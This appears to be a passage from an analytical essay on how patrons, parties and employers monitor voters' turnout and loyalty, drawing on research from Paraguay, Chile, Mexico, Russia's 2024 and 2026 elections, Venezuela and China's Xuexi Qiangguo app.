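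Finan and Schechter acknowledge that their result fits three explanations. Obligation may replace enforcement, as Hicken and Nathan's argument suggests. Middlemen may be paying known supporters to turn out, and people who return favours take less money to mobilise. Or middlemen and voters may be in a long-running exchange of the kind Stokes describes, which is easier to sustain with voters who dislike letting others down. In that case, this trait makes monitoring more effective, but monitoring is still needed.

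Duarte, who has mapped village networks in Paraguay with Finan, Schechter and Horacio Larreguy, argues that brokers use everyday social ties to work out which supporters of other parties are likely to return a favour, rather than monitoring them. In some countries, the sense of obligation to return favours is strong enough that reformers attack it. Finan and Schechter mention a senior Buddhist monk in Thailand who declared that taking one candidate's money and voting for another was not immoral.

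Picking reliable people also requires information, which a broker acquires by living among them for years. A party worker in a city district of 50,000 people lacks the knowledge that a village middleman has of nearly everyone on his list. Some patrons may do without checks because their brokers' personal knowledge is a good substitute, but it is hard to extend to strangers.

### Chile's landlords and the secret ballot

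Hiding the vote should weaken a patron's control over other people's votes only if that control depends on seeing them. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) examines what happened to landlords after Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Many of their workers were *inquilinos*, permanent farmhands who lived on the estate and often passed the arrangement on to their children. During debate on the reform, a Socialist senator claimed that his party would have had eighteen senators instead of nine without the old law.

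Baland and Robinson begin with farm work. A landlord could see what a plot produced but not how hard the worker had tried, so he paid well after a good harvest to encourage effort. This made the job better than working alone, and the worker would lose that advantage, called a rent, if he were dismissed, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's factories. Because the landlord already paid this rent to get the fields worked, he could use the same threat of dismissal to demand a vote.

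This makes it cheaper for a party to buy a worker's vote through the landlord than to buy an independent farmer's vote directly. Suppose the left-wing party will pay up to $10 for a vote, and a left-leaning man would dislike voting for the right as much as losing $4. The right must pay an independent farmer with those views $14, which is $10 to match the left's offer plus $4 to make up for his displeasure. It can buy an equally left-leaning farmhand's vote from a right-wing landlord for $10. The farmhand isn't compensated for his displeasure, but he accepts it because the job is still worth keeping. The dollar figures are invented, but the gap between the two prices follows from the model whenever the landlord controls the vote and both parties are bidding.

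A landlord can control a worker's vote only if he can see it. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, right-wing parties did much better in municipalities where inquilinos, workers tied to a landlord's estate, made up a larger share of the electorate. Baland and Robinson found that this difference disappeared completely after the reform. In a later paper, quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, they report that land prices fell by about 26 percent in the areas where these ties between landlord and worker predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with an estate as well as for the land.

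This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that loosened landlords' hold on the same districts at the same time would have produced a similar pattern. It is still the strongest evidence here that being able to see votes matters to a patron, because the reform directly affected landlords' ability to see them, and both votes and land prices changed in line with the theory.

The evidence on landlords does not contradict what Finan and Schechter found in Paraguay, because landlords and village middlemen have very different kinds of leverage. A middleman relies on a gift he has already given, whereas a landlord could take away a man's work and home. Baland and Robinson suggest that this kind of control was weaker in cities partly because urban workers had better alternatives and partly because their employers found it harder to monitor their political activity.

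### Gifts that make voters doubt the secret ballot

Ascencio and Chang argue that a gift can make voters believe that a party sees how they vote, because a party seems unlikely to spend money on people it cannot watch. In a statistical model of data from a 2012 Mexican survey, an estimated 74 percent of people who had received no offer agreed completely that their vote was secret, compared with 64 percent of those who had received one. But parties might have made offers to people who already doubted that their vote was secret, so Ascencio and Chang ran an experiment.

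In one study, 1,043 Mexicans imagined an election in which they supported one of the two leading candidates. Some read that a broker working for the rival had offered them goods, while others read that he had not. All then judged how likely it was that the broker could find out how they voted. Among those who read about an offer, 34 percent answered "not likely at all", compared with 40.5 percent of the others, and 16.3 percent thought it very likely, compared with 11.8 percent. A real offer from someone the voter knows could have a larger or smaller effect.

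The effect was far larger in a laboratory game that 70 students played in Abu Dhabi. One student played a candidate, who had a 40 percent chance of being able to see the voter's choice. Only the candidate knew whether he could see it. He could offer 40 tokens for the vote. If a candidate who could see the vote made an offer and the voter did not support him, the voter lost 40 tokens. After twelve rounds, Ascencio and Chang surveyed 60 of the students, and 83 percent thought a candidate who made an offer could see the vote, compared with 10 percent for a candidate who made none. An offer raised the estimated chance of a vote for that candidate from 6 to 63 percent.

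Candidates' behavior mostly justified this suspicion. Those who could monitor made an offer about 64 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who could not. But the game gave candidates who could not monitor little reason to bluff. Turning an opponent into a supporter raised a candidate's chance of winning 200 tokens from 40 to 60 percent, which is worth 40 tokens on average, exactly the price of the gift. Outside the game, if a bag of groceries costs a party less than a vote is worth to it, even parties that cannot monitor votes have a reason to hand out groceries. Voters who noticed that defectors were never punished would then stop taking the gift as a warning.

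In this account, voters can go on believing they are monitored after monitoring stops, but someone must occasionally punish a defector to keep that belief credible. Checks that took little effort would make defectors easier to punish. They would also help a party that had been bluffing, because it could start the monitoring its voters already feared.

### Roll calls before the vote

Szwarcberg studied the 137 candidates who won council seats in seven Argentine municipalities in 2005 and found that 63 of them took attendance at rallies. A councillor's secretary in Córdoba told her they used alphabetical Excel sheets of welfare recipients, public employees and people who had asked for favours. People at rallies kept interrupting Szwarcberg's conversations with party workers to make sure the workers had seen them.

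An unemployed man whom Szwarcberg calls José missed a rally and lost a benefit of 350 pesos a month, then worth about $100. The local broker, Enrique, told him the programme lasted only four months. José had been drawing the money for almost a year and knew a neighbour who was still getting it after more than four months. Enrique replied that the neighbour was a good lad who always came when asked. José told her that once people heard what had happened, nobody missed a rally again.

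Szwarcberg also cites an example from the political scientist Steven Levitsky. Two weeks before a party primary, a Peronist broker who distributed 400 food parcels a month warned the recipients that anyone who did not vote would come off the list. Such cases show that some parties watch individuals and cut them off, but they concern attendance and turnout, and neither involves a party discovering whom somebody voted for.

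Szwarcberg argues that parties check who attends rallies so that they don't have to check votes, because a person who has publicly sided with one candidate can expect little from the others. Nichter and Nunnari's *Declared Support and Clientelism* extends the idea to other public declarations. Declaring support makes a citizen more credible as a long-term client, though in some places it also invites punishment if the candidate loses. A politician may find a flag on a house convincing because an opportunist would hesitate to take that risk.

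In Szwarcberg's study, 74 of the 137 councillors did not take attendance. She assumes they relied on reciprocity, but some may instead have had brokers who knew everyone by sight and needed no list. The councillors who did take attendance may have done so mainly to evaluate their brokers rather than to punish absentees.

### Brokers who keep the money

Parties hire brokers because brokers know which neighbours would vote for the party if taken to the polls. The party does not know this itself, so it has trouble telling whether a broker did the work. *Parties, Brokers and Voter Mobilization* (Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín, 2015) studies this problem in Mexico, where parties illegally hire taxis and buses to carry voters. A driver can earn up to 2,000 pesos, about $150, for a day of trips to the polling station. In 2012 the monitoring group Alianza Cívica estimated that 14 percent of voters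 arrived this way.

In their model, the broker chooses whether to do the work. Let w be the promised wage, C the value of the time, fuel and favours the broker puts into the work, and p the chance that the party can tell whether the broker did it.

1. A broker who does the work ends the day with w − C.
2. A broker who does nothing still collects w unless the party finds out, so this is worth (1 − p)w on average.
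3. The broker therefore works if w − C ≥ (1 − p)w, which simplifies to pw ≥ C.

The lowest wage that gets the work done is C/p, where C is what the work costs the broker and p is the chance that the party detects idleness. Becker's condition for obedience has the same form, with the lost wage as the penalty. Suppose a day's work costs a driver $30. He will work for $60 if the party can detect idleness half the time, but he needs $150 if it can detect it only one time in five. Better information lets a party pay less for each broker's effort, and Larreguy and colleagues show that it will then buy more effort.

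Some Mexican parties check by name whether a broker's voters turned out. The broker fills in a form listing the people he promises to bring, with their addresses and voter card numbers. On election day, party representatives at the polling station compare his list with the list of citizens who have voted, a method known as the "bingo system". In most places, however, parties just look at the election results and withhold the broker's bonus if the results are disappointing.

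Election results are a crude measure of a broker's effort, because a broker can work hard in a bad year. Larreguy and colleagues found a rule that makes the measure slightly better in some places. A Mexican polling station may serve at most 750 registered voters, so a precinct with 751 has two stations, in the same or adjacent buildings, with the voters divided by surname. The party then sees two results for that precinct instead of one. If both are poor, the broker probably shirked. If only one is poor, bad luck is more likely, since shirking should hurt both alike.

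The researchers compared about 27,700 polling-station results from five national elections between 2000 and 2012, all in precincts within 20 voters of such a threshold. Crossing it raised turnout by 0.85 percentage points, or about six extra voters in a precinct of 751 people. Nearly all the gain went to the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed Mexico for 71 years, and the conservative National Action Party (PAN). The left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), which campaigned against vote buying, gained almost nothing.

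| Party | Average vote, as a share of registered voters | Measured gain from an extra station | Gain if all parties had shared the new voters in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRI | 19% | 0.45 points | 0.30 points |
| PAN | 17% | 0.41 points | 0.27 points |
| PRD | 10% | 0.03 points | 0.16 points |

A second station also shortens the queue, which could raise turnout without brokers. Larreguy and colleagues argue that shorter queues should have helped the PRD as well. The last column, calculated from their averages, suggests that this argument is weaker than it sounds. A proportional gain for the PRD would have been only 0.16 points, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.08, so chance could account for the shortfall.

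The evidence on distance is stronger. Rural voters favour the PRI and travel farther to vote, so as distance grows, brokers have more PRI supporters to bring to the polls, until the trips cost too much to be worthwhile. The model therefore predicts that the PRI's gain will rise with distance and then fall. The measured gain peaked at more than one percent of registered voters, in precincts where people lived about 1.5 kilometres from the polls. The PAN, which is stronger in towns, showed no such peak. Shorter queues would not obviously produce that pattern.

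Six voters per precinct is a small effect, but the second result also gave the party only a little more information, because it would have known the precinct's total anyway. A record of which passengers each driver had delivered would add much more. It might also change what parties pay for. *Incentivizing Brokers in Clientelist Parties*, a theoretical study, compares rewarding brokers for votes with rewarding them for the effort the party infers, and finds that paying for effort works best when the party can infer it fairly precisely.

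Other brokers seem to work without much supervision. Mexico's national teachers' union, the largest union in Latin America, has used thousands of teachers to mobilise voters for its allies. In *Political Brokers*, published in the American Journal of Political Science, Larreguy, César Montiel Olea and Querubín compared precincts that voted in schools, where teachers can more easily act as brokers, with precincts that voted elsewhere. As the union changed its alliances over time, votes in the school precincts followed those changes more closely. An extra polling station, which should have helped the union monitor its teachers, made no detectable difference.

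In 2006 the union backed the PAN's presidential candidate, and its effect on the vote disappeared. Teachers had long-standing ties to the PRI and none to the PAN. The researchers conclude that partisan attachment, rather than monitoring, made the union effective. That seems right for the years when leaders and teachers wanted the same thing, but the 2006 failure shows that a party can leave partisan brokers unmonitored only as long as it asks for something they are willing to do. Leaders who could have seen which teachers were campaigning, and withheld promotions from the rest, might have had more success.

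### Employers as brokers

Frye and colleagues measured how common workplace pressure was in Russia in 2011 and looked at which firms had campaigned among their staff. State-owned firms and firms that sold to the state were more likely to have done so. So were firms with assets that are hard to move, which leaves their owners exposed to official pressure. Firms that provided substantial benefits besides wages also campaigned more. This fits the logic of rents, because a dismissed worker loses those benefits along with the pay.

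Two of Frye and colleagues' findings fit the theory less well. The evidence on local labour markets was mixed, although the threat of dismissal should frighten people more where jobs are scarce. Large firms also campaigned more than small ones, even though a director with thousands of workers finds it harder to monitor who voted. They attribute this to economies of scale. A large firm also has a personnel department with a complete staff list, so checking one more person may take less effort than the size of the workforce suggests.

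Some employers arrange the vote so that they can easily watch it. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, in *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*, describe an electronics factory in Ryazan that declared the Sunday of the 2012 presidential election a working day. Managers told employees, on the factory's letterhead, to obtain absentee ballots and vote at work, so anyone who failed to vote would also have been missing from the shift. According to press reports, those who refused risked dismissal.

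The same study includes an experiment in a survey of 4,200 Russians after the 2014 regional elections. The experiment varied who asked people to vote and what reward or threat came with the request. Requests from employers were more effective than those from party activists or local officials. Threats worked better than gifts overall. A threat to punish an individual did only slightly better than a gift, and worse than a request with nothing attached, but a threat to punish the whole workplace for low turnout did much better. Individual threats were most effective when they came from an employer.

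Frye and colleagues measured answers to a questionnaire, and people may not like to admit that a personal threat would move them. If the ranking holds in real elections, verifying individual behavior is less valuable, because a patron needs only a department's turnout figure to punish the whole department. Colleagues may then check on one another, since each absentee puts everyone's bonus at risk. As with Singapore's ward counts, people who obeyed also suffer, though a patron who knew the names could spare them.

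In their surveys, Frye and colleagues found that workplace pressure was also common outside Russia, in Venezuela, Turkey, Algeria, Nigeria, Indonesia and Ukraine.

### Was checking too expensive or unnecessary?

A party that does not monitor voters may have found that monitoring cost more than it was worth and settled for something cheaper. Or it may not have needed monitoring, because the people it approached would have supported it anyway or because its gifts served some other purpose. A village with no lists and no punishments fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite forecasts. Cheap software removes the obstacle if the obstacle was cost, but if monitoring was unnecessary, the software will go unused or will not change what voters do.

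The shortage of recorded punishments does not prove that patrons make no threats, because when a threat works, people comply and the patron has nobody to punish. Enrique cut off one man and then had full attendance. A researcher who arrived six months later would have seen apparently willing crowds and no enforcement. The absence of lists, checkers and rumours about checkers is better evidence that there is no threat, because a patron needs at least one of these to make a threat believable.

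Whether checking limits patronage probably depends on the relationship. Research in Paraguay makes it plausible that checks are mostly unnecessary for small gifts in places where brokers know everyone. Chile's landlords, however, lost control of votes when they could no longer see how people voted, and Mexican parties got more from hired brokers when they could judge the brokers slightly better. Russia's decision to send "mobilizers" into workplaces before the 2026 elections suggests that its authorities still thought supervision worthwhile. Graham and colleagues consider monitoring, choosing suitable people and using social networks as ways to maintain these relationships.

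The most direct test would be a case where checking became cheaper in some places before others, for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, a state company might introduce attendance software at half of its sites one year and at the rest the next. If cost had been the obstacle, managers at the early sites would start comparing rally attendance with the staff list, and more reluctant employees would turn up. If checking was unnecessary, managers would ignore the new records or use them without affecting attendance.

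Even a clear rise in attendance could come from fear of the software rather than from anything it recorded. To separate the two, researchers would want to compare sites where the system was running with sites where managers had announced it but not yet switched it on. They could hardly set up such a trial themselves, since that would mean helping employers coerce people, but companies often announce systems months before they work, and those delays could provide the comparison.

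Changes in whom brokers approach would also help show whether the difficulty of checking limits patronage. A broker who cannot check has to choose people who return favours or who already support the party. If checking became easy, he could also approach strangers and people who dislike the party, and the link that Finan and Schechter found between reciprocity and offers should weaken. If the link stayed as strong as before, voters were probably complying out of obligation all along.

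Investigators who obtained a party's rally sheets and the following year's welfare records could check whether attendance affected people's benefits. If absentees lost their payments more often than similar people who attended, the party was enforcing a bargain with individuals. If absentees kept their payments but brokers with short lists lost their posts, the party was monitoring its brokers.

Mexico's "bingo system" already lets parties compare promised names with actual voters, yet most rely on polling-station results. No new technology is needed to test whether the labor involved deters them. If it does, name-by-name checks should be more common where a party has plenty of volunteers. If parties with idle volunteers still don't check, they presumably have little use for the names.

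## Checking attendance and turnout

A Mexican party with a representative inside the polling station can tick off its voters as they arrive. A hospital or factory seldom has anyone inside, so managers who want to know which of their staff voted must get the official roll or make employees bring back proof. Russian managers have tried most of the available methods. For the September 2026 election to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, they used scanned codes, phone calls, photographs of ballots and, apparently, records from the online voting system, and they assigned more supervisors to check turnout.

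### Ways of proving presence

| Method | Who acted? | What, when and where? | With what content? | How people can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper roll | A name and a signature | Arrival at a known place | Nothing | Sign for a friend, or sign and leave |
| Token from the door | Nobody in particular | Someone went there | Nothing | Borrow one |
| Group photo | Faces, to a viewer who knows them | Presence at one moment, on an uncertain date | Any placards in view | Pose and leave, or reuse an old picture |
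| Scanned code | A phone, or whatever number its user types | A scan at a recorded time | Nothing | Scan a copy of the code at home |
| Phone location | A phone | The phone was nearby at a recorded time | Nothing | Send the phone with a colleague, or fake its location |
| Call-in number | A phone | A call at a recorded time, from anywhere | Nothing | Call from home |
| Face recognition | A face that matches a photo on file | Presence before a camera at a recorded time | Nothing, unless the camera also catches a placard | Hide the face, or leave after passing the camera |
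| Ballot photo | Whoever sends it | A ballot with a mark on it | A choice, or what looks like one | Fake the mark, or alter the ballot afterwards |

Paper methods survive alongside the electronic ones. Golos (2024), a Russian election-monitoring movement that has since closed, collected examples during the September 2024 regional elections. At two factories in the city of Kovrov, department heads had orders to report the names of employees who had voted. In Togliatti, polling station officials handed out calendars beside the ballot box, and workers at the carmaker AvtoVAZ had to show them to prove they had been there. A foreman can check a calendar at a glance, but it has no name on it, so a worker who picked up two could give one to a friend.

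Phone location is harder to cheat. RFE/RL's *Leaked Document Details How The Kremlin Manages Russia's Elections* describes leaflets that managers gave to workers at a gas-processing plant in Astrakhan before the presidential election of March 2024. The plant's 5,000 workers were to receive a text message with a link and open it at the polling station. The link would then locate the phone and tell the management that its owner had voted. Many regions used a similar service called Geo-SMS, which belonged to United Russia, the ruling party. An analysis by Golos (2024) sets out how it worked that September:

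1. The voter scans a printed code at the polling station, which opens a page on United Russia's website.
2. The voter types in a phone number, and the service looks for it in the party's database.
3. If the number is there, the service texts a link to that phone. If not, the page replies that the phone is not registered.
4. The voter opens the link and confirms the phone's location, and the service records a visit to the polling station.

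An employee who scanned a copy of the code at home could open the link but would fail the location check. In March the system would not register anyone more than 150 metres from the polling station, according to instructions that Golos collected, and reports in September put the limit at 50 metres. One employee could still carry five colleagues' phones to the polling station. A voter could also confirm their location and leave without voting, but the trip is most of the burden, so someone who has made it has little reason not to vote unless they dislike voting itself.

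The service also needs a list of the people expected to turn up. United Russia said that Geo-SMS was only for supporters who had agreed to let the party process their data. A member of the election commission in the resort of Gelendzhik tested this by entering the phone numbers of about 50 local polling station heads. Only four were missing from the database, although several other parties had nominated some of the heads. The number of an acquaintance who opposed United Russia but worked for a state-funded organisation was also in the database. This was one critic's test in one town, but a list made up only of consenting supporters is very unlikely to have included so many of these people.

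All these phone methods require employees to supply the evidence, so anyone who fails to do so looks absent, even a nurse whose battery dies at the polling station. Face recognition does not depend on her phone or her cooperation. A camera at the gate photographs everyone who passes, and software compares the faces with the pictures in the personnel files. Employees can no longer fake attendance by lending a phone to a colleague, although a bad angle or a scarf can still make someone who came look absent.

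A location link works at least as well for a rally as for an election. The organiser sets the radius around the square instead of the polling place, and can send a second link an hour later to identify people who left early.

### The Duma election of September 2026

United Russia held primaries in the last week of May, open to voters outside the party, and gave regional officials turnout targets of 10 percent or more. Pertsev (2026), in *United Russia sets turnout targets for party primaries*, quotes a consultant who advised working with 15 percent of voters to get 10 percent, because some would fall ill or leave town. Other sources told him that the primaries tested the databases of dependent voters and how many public-sector workers would actually turn out. In a video, a state employee named Yekaterina complained that she had to send her superiors a photo or screenshots of her vote and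 recruit three acquaintances.

In August Meduza reported on the "mobilizers", mid-level managers whom the presidential administration had made responsible for turnout. Each had to track whether several dozen employees voted. One political strategist said that deputy head teachers, deputy chief physicians and personnel departments had previously been enough for this work. Some regions and companies had already used such overseers, and the practice was now spreading nationwide. Senior managers looked for sociable, ambitious people who wanted to stay on good terms with their bosses, but appointed someone even if nobody suitable came forward. The mobilizers took psychology courses, which one deputy governor considered a waste of time because anyone who did not already understand that people had to be made to vote would not learn it there.

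If each mobilizer supervised 40 people, an employer with 10,000 staff would need 250 mobilizers. Strategists attributed the extra effort to voters' apathy and discontent over the war and the economy. One pollster had just found that approval of United Russia had dropped from 37 to 33 percent.

Voting ran from Friday 18 to Sunday 20 September. Most of the information about workplace checks came through Na Ravnykh, a legal aid project, whose findings Meduza summarised three days after the polls closed. Vyacheslav Pilnikov, a coordinator of the teachers' union Uchitel, said school employees in Khabarovsk had to vote for the mayor, Sergei Kravchuk, or a United Russia deputy, Maxim Ivanov. They had to send the principal a photo of the completed ballot and call a designated number, and a database called "We Are Together" recorded the call. School administrations had entered the employees' phone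 numbers without asking them.

A call proves almost nothing, because a teacher can make it from her kitchen, but calls are listed automatically. The photo carries more information, but the principal had to open and look at each one. Together they would let the city see at any moment which schools were behind, while the principal dealt with individuals. The principals received their instructions only by word of mouth, so the strongest evidence of the scheme would be the database, the call records and the pictures on the principals' phones.

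Other regions used simpler methods. In the Tula region, which did not have online voting, officials asked employees to scan a code at the polling station to take part in a "quiz". In Yakutsk, homeroom teachers had to report every two hours on which pupils' parents had voted, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma elections begin with record online turnout* (2026). This must have taken up most of a teacher's working day, and it extended the check to parents who did not work for the state.

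Officials in Bashkortostan were less careful than those in Khabarovsk. The education department of the Ufa district sent the heads of 49 schools and kindergartens an instruction to register to vote in the district and support particular candidates, according to Radio Svoboda's *Бюджетники рассказывают о давлении перед выборами в Думу*, a report on pressure on state employees before the Duma election. Making people vote at a chosen polling station is a way to watch them, and Re: Russia, summarising Golos's observations of the 2024 presidential election, describes the practice as a mechanism of mass control.

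Managers in Moscow could apparently tell who had voted without asking staff for proof. One employee told Na Ravnykh that her workplace had warned her to expect reminders for three days, because "it's obvious who has voted". Another said that the management "sees from the lists" who had refused. The lists may have come from the online voting system, which voters enter through their personal accounts on a government website. After the 2024 presidential election, Golos said it had information that state-linked organisations in Moscow had received lists of employees who voted online, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian presidential vote an imitation election watchdog Golos says* (2024). Managers could also have been bluffing. Employees could find out by asking colleagues who had already voted whether they still got reminders, since a manager without a list would have to send them to everyone.

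The reminders suggest that these checks served more to get people to vote than to punish those who did not. A manager who learns on Friday afternoon that a clerk has not voted still has the whole weekend to call her. One of Pertsev's sources said that in the primaries, public-sector workers were almost never punished for disobeying, but mostly obeyed to avoid conflict with management. The condition pF ≥ e can hold even when the penalty F is no worse than an awkward conversation, because p is close to 1 and the burden e can be a few minutes at a computer. But the Communist Party's branch in the Altai region said that workers there faced dismissal if they did not vote online for specific candidates.

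On the first morning of voting in 2026, both the federal and the Moscow online voting systems put voters into a virtual queue. Experts cited in Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) attributed this to the many public-sector employees who had to vote and report back by midday. Moscow's election commission blamed attacks on the system. A Communist Party observer's record from two years earlier lends some support to the experts' explanation. It showed unusual peaks in Moscow's online voting at eight in the morning and at noon on the first day, which employers' deadlines would produce, though this does not rule out an attack in 2026.

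### What 74 and 217 cases can show

Na Ravnykh counted 74 cases of coercion to vote. A public map of violations listed about 217 cases of coercion and other administrative abuse. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some cases twice. Both count cases rather than people, and a case may involve one clerk or a whole university. Russian Election Monitor names several large universities among the places involved.

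Most people under pressure will not report it, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. An employee needs to know that the project exists, trust it, and have something to send. Employees can screenshot an order in a staff chat but have nothing to send if the order was spoken, so the reports would normally underrepresent the careful officials of Khabarovsk. For the same reason, a fall in reports could mean that there is less coercion or that officials are hiding it better. Comparisons with earlier elections are even less reliable because Golos, which received reports of coerced voting from at least 60 regions in 2024, no longer exists.

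The counts do show that similar demands appeared at many separate institutions, so a few overzealous managers are an unlikely explanation. According to *В ОП рассказали о фейках, поступивших в первый день голосования на выборах* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, Russia's Civic Chamber classed reports of forced voting on the first day among the election's "fakes". Some reports may well have been false. But Meduza's sources inside regional administrations and a state corporation had described the plan a month earlier, and they had no obvious reason to invent a scheme they were helping to run.

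The official results cannot show whether the checks worked, because nobody can say how much of the turnout came from reluctant employees and how much from invented ballots. In February Pertsev had expected the system to falter because personnel departments relied on WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram to follow turnout hour by hour, and the government had blocked the first two and slowed down the third. The government was promoting its own messenger, MAX, but people used it much less. Pertsev predicted that officials would have to lower their targets or falsify more votes. Officials later announced a turnout of almost 60 percent and 58 percent of the party-list vote for United Russia. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Duma Elections and the Politics of War* (2026) reports independent estimates of the party's genuine support at roughly 34 to 36 percent, and signs of much more extensive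 vote-rigging than in 2021, which fits Pertsev's second possibility of more falsification.

Nothing in these accounts of September 2026 required AI. An ordinary database can log a call or record a scan, and people did the rest, from sending reminders to looking at ballot photos. The number of supervisors was growing, so better software had evidently not replaced them. One reason may be that identifying absentees does not by itself get them to vote.

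### Turnout is not a vote

The deputy governor who scoffed at the psychology courses also told Meduza that when turnout was coerced in the past, an organiser who had to bring in 100 people would bring them, but "at best half, or maybe just 30" would vote for pro-government candidates. This is one official's impression, and he was arguing for more careful work with voters, but it would be odd for someone in his position to make it up.

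Suppose 1,000 people vote without pressure and 35 percent of them choose the ruling party. The party's managers then verify the attendance of another 200 people.

| Support among the 200 | Party's votes out of 1,200 | Party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 410 | 34.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 550 | 45.8% |

A perfect attendance check slightly reduces the party's vote share at the lower of the official's two figures and adds two and a half points at the higher one. At the higher figure, the party would gain almost eleven points if it could also control how people vote. Cheaper attendance checks make it easier to raise turnout, but the larger gain depends on seeing or influencing people's votes.

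High turnout can still be valuable to the authorities. Olga Sidelnikova, a former Moscow district official who now lives abroad, told RFE/RL that turnout was their weak spot. Once people came, she said, officials could produce any result they liked, because they controlled the commissions and there was no independent monitoring. She had published a leaked presentation of the campaign strategy for the region of Udmurtia. The goal was to raise turnout from about 55 to 80 percent, and municipal administrations were to monitor it through their representatives on polling station commissions. Pertsev (2024), in *"Big Brother" of Russian elections*, writes that mass coercion also made official results more believable, because people had seen their relatives and colleagues go to vote.

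Pertsev considers ballot photos an unreliable check on how people voted. Employees have learned to fake a tick by laying a thread across the box, which can look like a pen stroke in a phone picture. A voter can also make a real mark, photograph it, and then spoil the ballot by adding a second mark. Even voting as a group does not guarantee the result. Pertsev mentions soldiers and shift workers who voted together at polling stations that still did not favour the government's candidates.

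Online voting is more threatening because the authorities run the platforms, and Pertsev expects that most people who depend on the state will not risk testing whether officials look at their votes. The strictest employers may also make staff vote at work, on a computer or phone that a supervisor can watch. In that case the supervisor sees who voted, when, where and for whom, and needs no access to the platform at all. (Some voting systems let people replace a vote that they cast under pressure.)

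If people vote more obediently online, the government should do better there. Golos found in 2024 that in most regions the government did better online than at the polling stations Golos considered honest. Comparing results cannot show how much of this gap is due to fear, fraud on the platform, or differences between online voters and the rest. The head of Russia's election commission told President Putin that 66 percent of online voters were women and 44 percent were aged 36 to 50, which suggests to Pertsev that they were teachers, doctors and civil servants.

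Some of the same people are unwilling to leave a digital trace. When United Russia moved its primaries online during the pandemic, turnout dropped sharply, even though the party was calling on its usual dependent voters. Pertsev attributes the drop to people who would go to a polling station under orders but did not want to give an internet platform their passport details. The electronic check made obeying more burdensome for them.

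### Venezuela's carnet de la patria

Venezuela's government used the same card to distribute benefits and check turnout. It introduced the carnet de la patria, or fatherland card, in the winter of 2016–17 and increasingly tied it to subsidised food, cash bonuses and other help that poor households relied on. For the presidential election of May 2018, the ruling party set up stands known as "red points" near polling stations. Many voters had the code on their card scanned there, hoping for a prize that President Nicolás Maduro had promised.

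Later that year, Angus Berwick of Reuters described the system behind the card in *How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control*. The Chinese company ZTE had helped build the system's database, which recorded people's income, medical history, state benefits, party membership and whether they had voted.

A scan at a red point identified the card and recorded the time and place. It didn't show that the holder went on to vote, and a relative could bring the card. As in Russia, the check didn't reveal how anyone voted. A Russian manager who learned that a teacher had stayed at home could threaten only what the school controlled, but the Venezuelan state stored the scan record in the same system as the family's benefits.

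Many voters did not know what the scan revealed, and some officials took advantage of this. An organiser of a food handout committee told Reuters that government managers had instructed her to tell recipients their votes could be tracked. A family that believed her would have had reason both to turn up and to vote for Maduro, although the scanner could confirm neither.

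## Checking posts, likes and study apps

A scan at one of Venezuela's red points, which were stands near polling stations, recorded only that somebody had brought a card there. A social media post leaves a fuller record, with the account name, the time and the whole text. Online expression is therefore the easiest display of loyalty to count, though also the hardest to interpret, because the account's owner may have copied the words, meant them as a joke or let someone else type them.

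### From counting to judging

Suppose an education department tells its teachers to share the mayor's post about a renovated school. One teacher shares it without comment. Another adds sarcastic praise, noting that the roof still leaks. A third pastes in a paragraph of praise that a colleague has sent round, and a fourth has her daughter share it from her phone. A fifth changes the settings so that only the deputy head can see the post. A simple program that compares the list of shares with the staff list will mark all five as having shared it.

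Catching the second teacher requires understanding what he wrote. A keyword search would miss his sarcasm, since "historic achievement" is just what the department hoped to read. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can check thousands of posts for sarcasm.

| What the patron wants to know | What the checker needs | Does it take a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Did this account like or share the post? | A list of the accounts that did, and a staff list that includes account names | No |
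| Did the teacher copy the comment? | The other teachers' comments | Not for exact copies, though it helps with reworded ones |
| Does the comment support the mayor? | A reader who gets the joke | Yes, if there are too many posts for people to read |
| Is the comment warm enough? | A reader and a standard of warmth | Yes, for the same reason |
| Did the teacher write it? | A witness | A model could only guess from the style |

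Scoring comments for enthusiasm also creates a new kind of dispute. If the program misses a teacher's share, she can show it on her profile, but she has no similar way to contest a score of four out of ten for enthusiasm, and the department may be unable to explain what would have earned a seven. Patrons who only count activity avoid this problem, and the two largest systems with a public record, in China and Serbia, mostly did that.

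### Xuexi Qiangguo

The Chinese Communist Party launched the study app Xuexi Qiangguo on New Year's Day 2019. The name means roughly "study to make the country strong", and its first half can also mean "study Xi", after the party leader, Xi Jinping. Users had to register with their real names and mobile numbers, according to the South China Morning Post, and name their employer, according to an AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The app's operators could therefore link activity on an account to a named person from the start.

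Users earned points by logging on, reading articles, watching videos, commenting and answering quizzes. The app tracked whether users stayed on an article, so opening and closing it was not enough. In early 2019 users could earn at most 66 points a day. According to a first-person account reproduced in Actipedia's *Xuexi Qiangguo*, people under pressure were usually expected to earn two or three dozen points a day, and sometimes more.

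Accounts differ on who had to use the app. Li Guang of Bitter Winter, an advocacy magazine, wrote that all party members, civil servants and teachers had to download it, as did members of the state-approved Protestant church (Li 2019, *Believers Mobilized to "Study Xi"*). AFP reported that it was not officially mandatory for civil servants, although one state worker felt pressured to use it. Both accounts can be true if local superiors turned encouragement from above into an order. Duncan (2019), in *China 'forces millions of people' to download app and earn points*, reported that many employers wanted daily screenshots of workers' progress or docked their pay for using the app too little. The Daily Dot repeats a complaint from someone whose mother, a teacher nearly 50 years old with failing eyesight, had to earn at least 40 points a day.

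The screenshots are puzzling because the app already stored each score with a name and an employer. Those managers presumably could not see the records, or found it easier to make each worker send in a screenshot. Screenshots also bring back some of the weaknesses of ballot photos, since anyone who can edit a picture can change a 12 into a 42.

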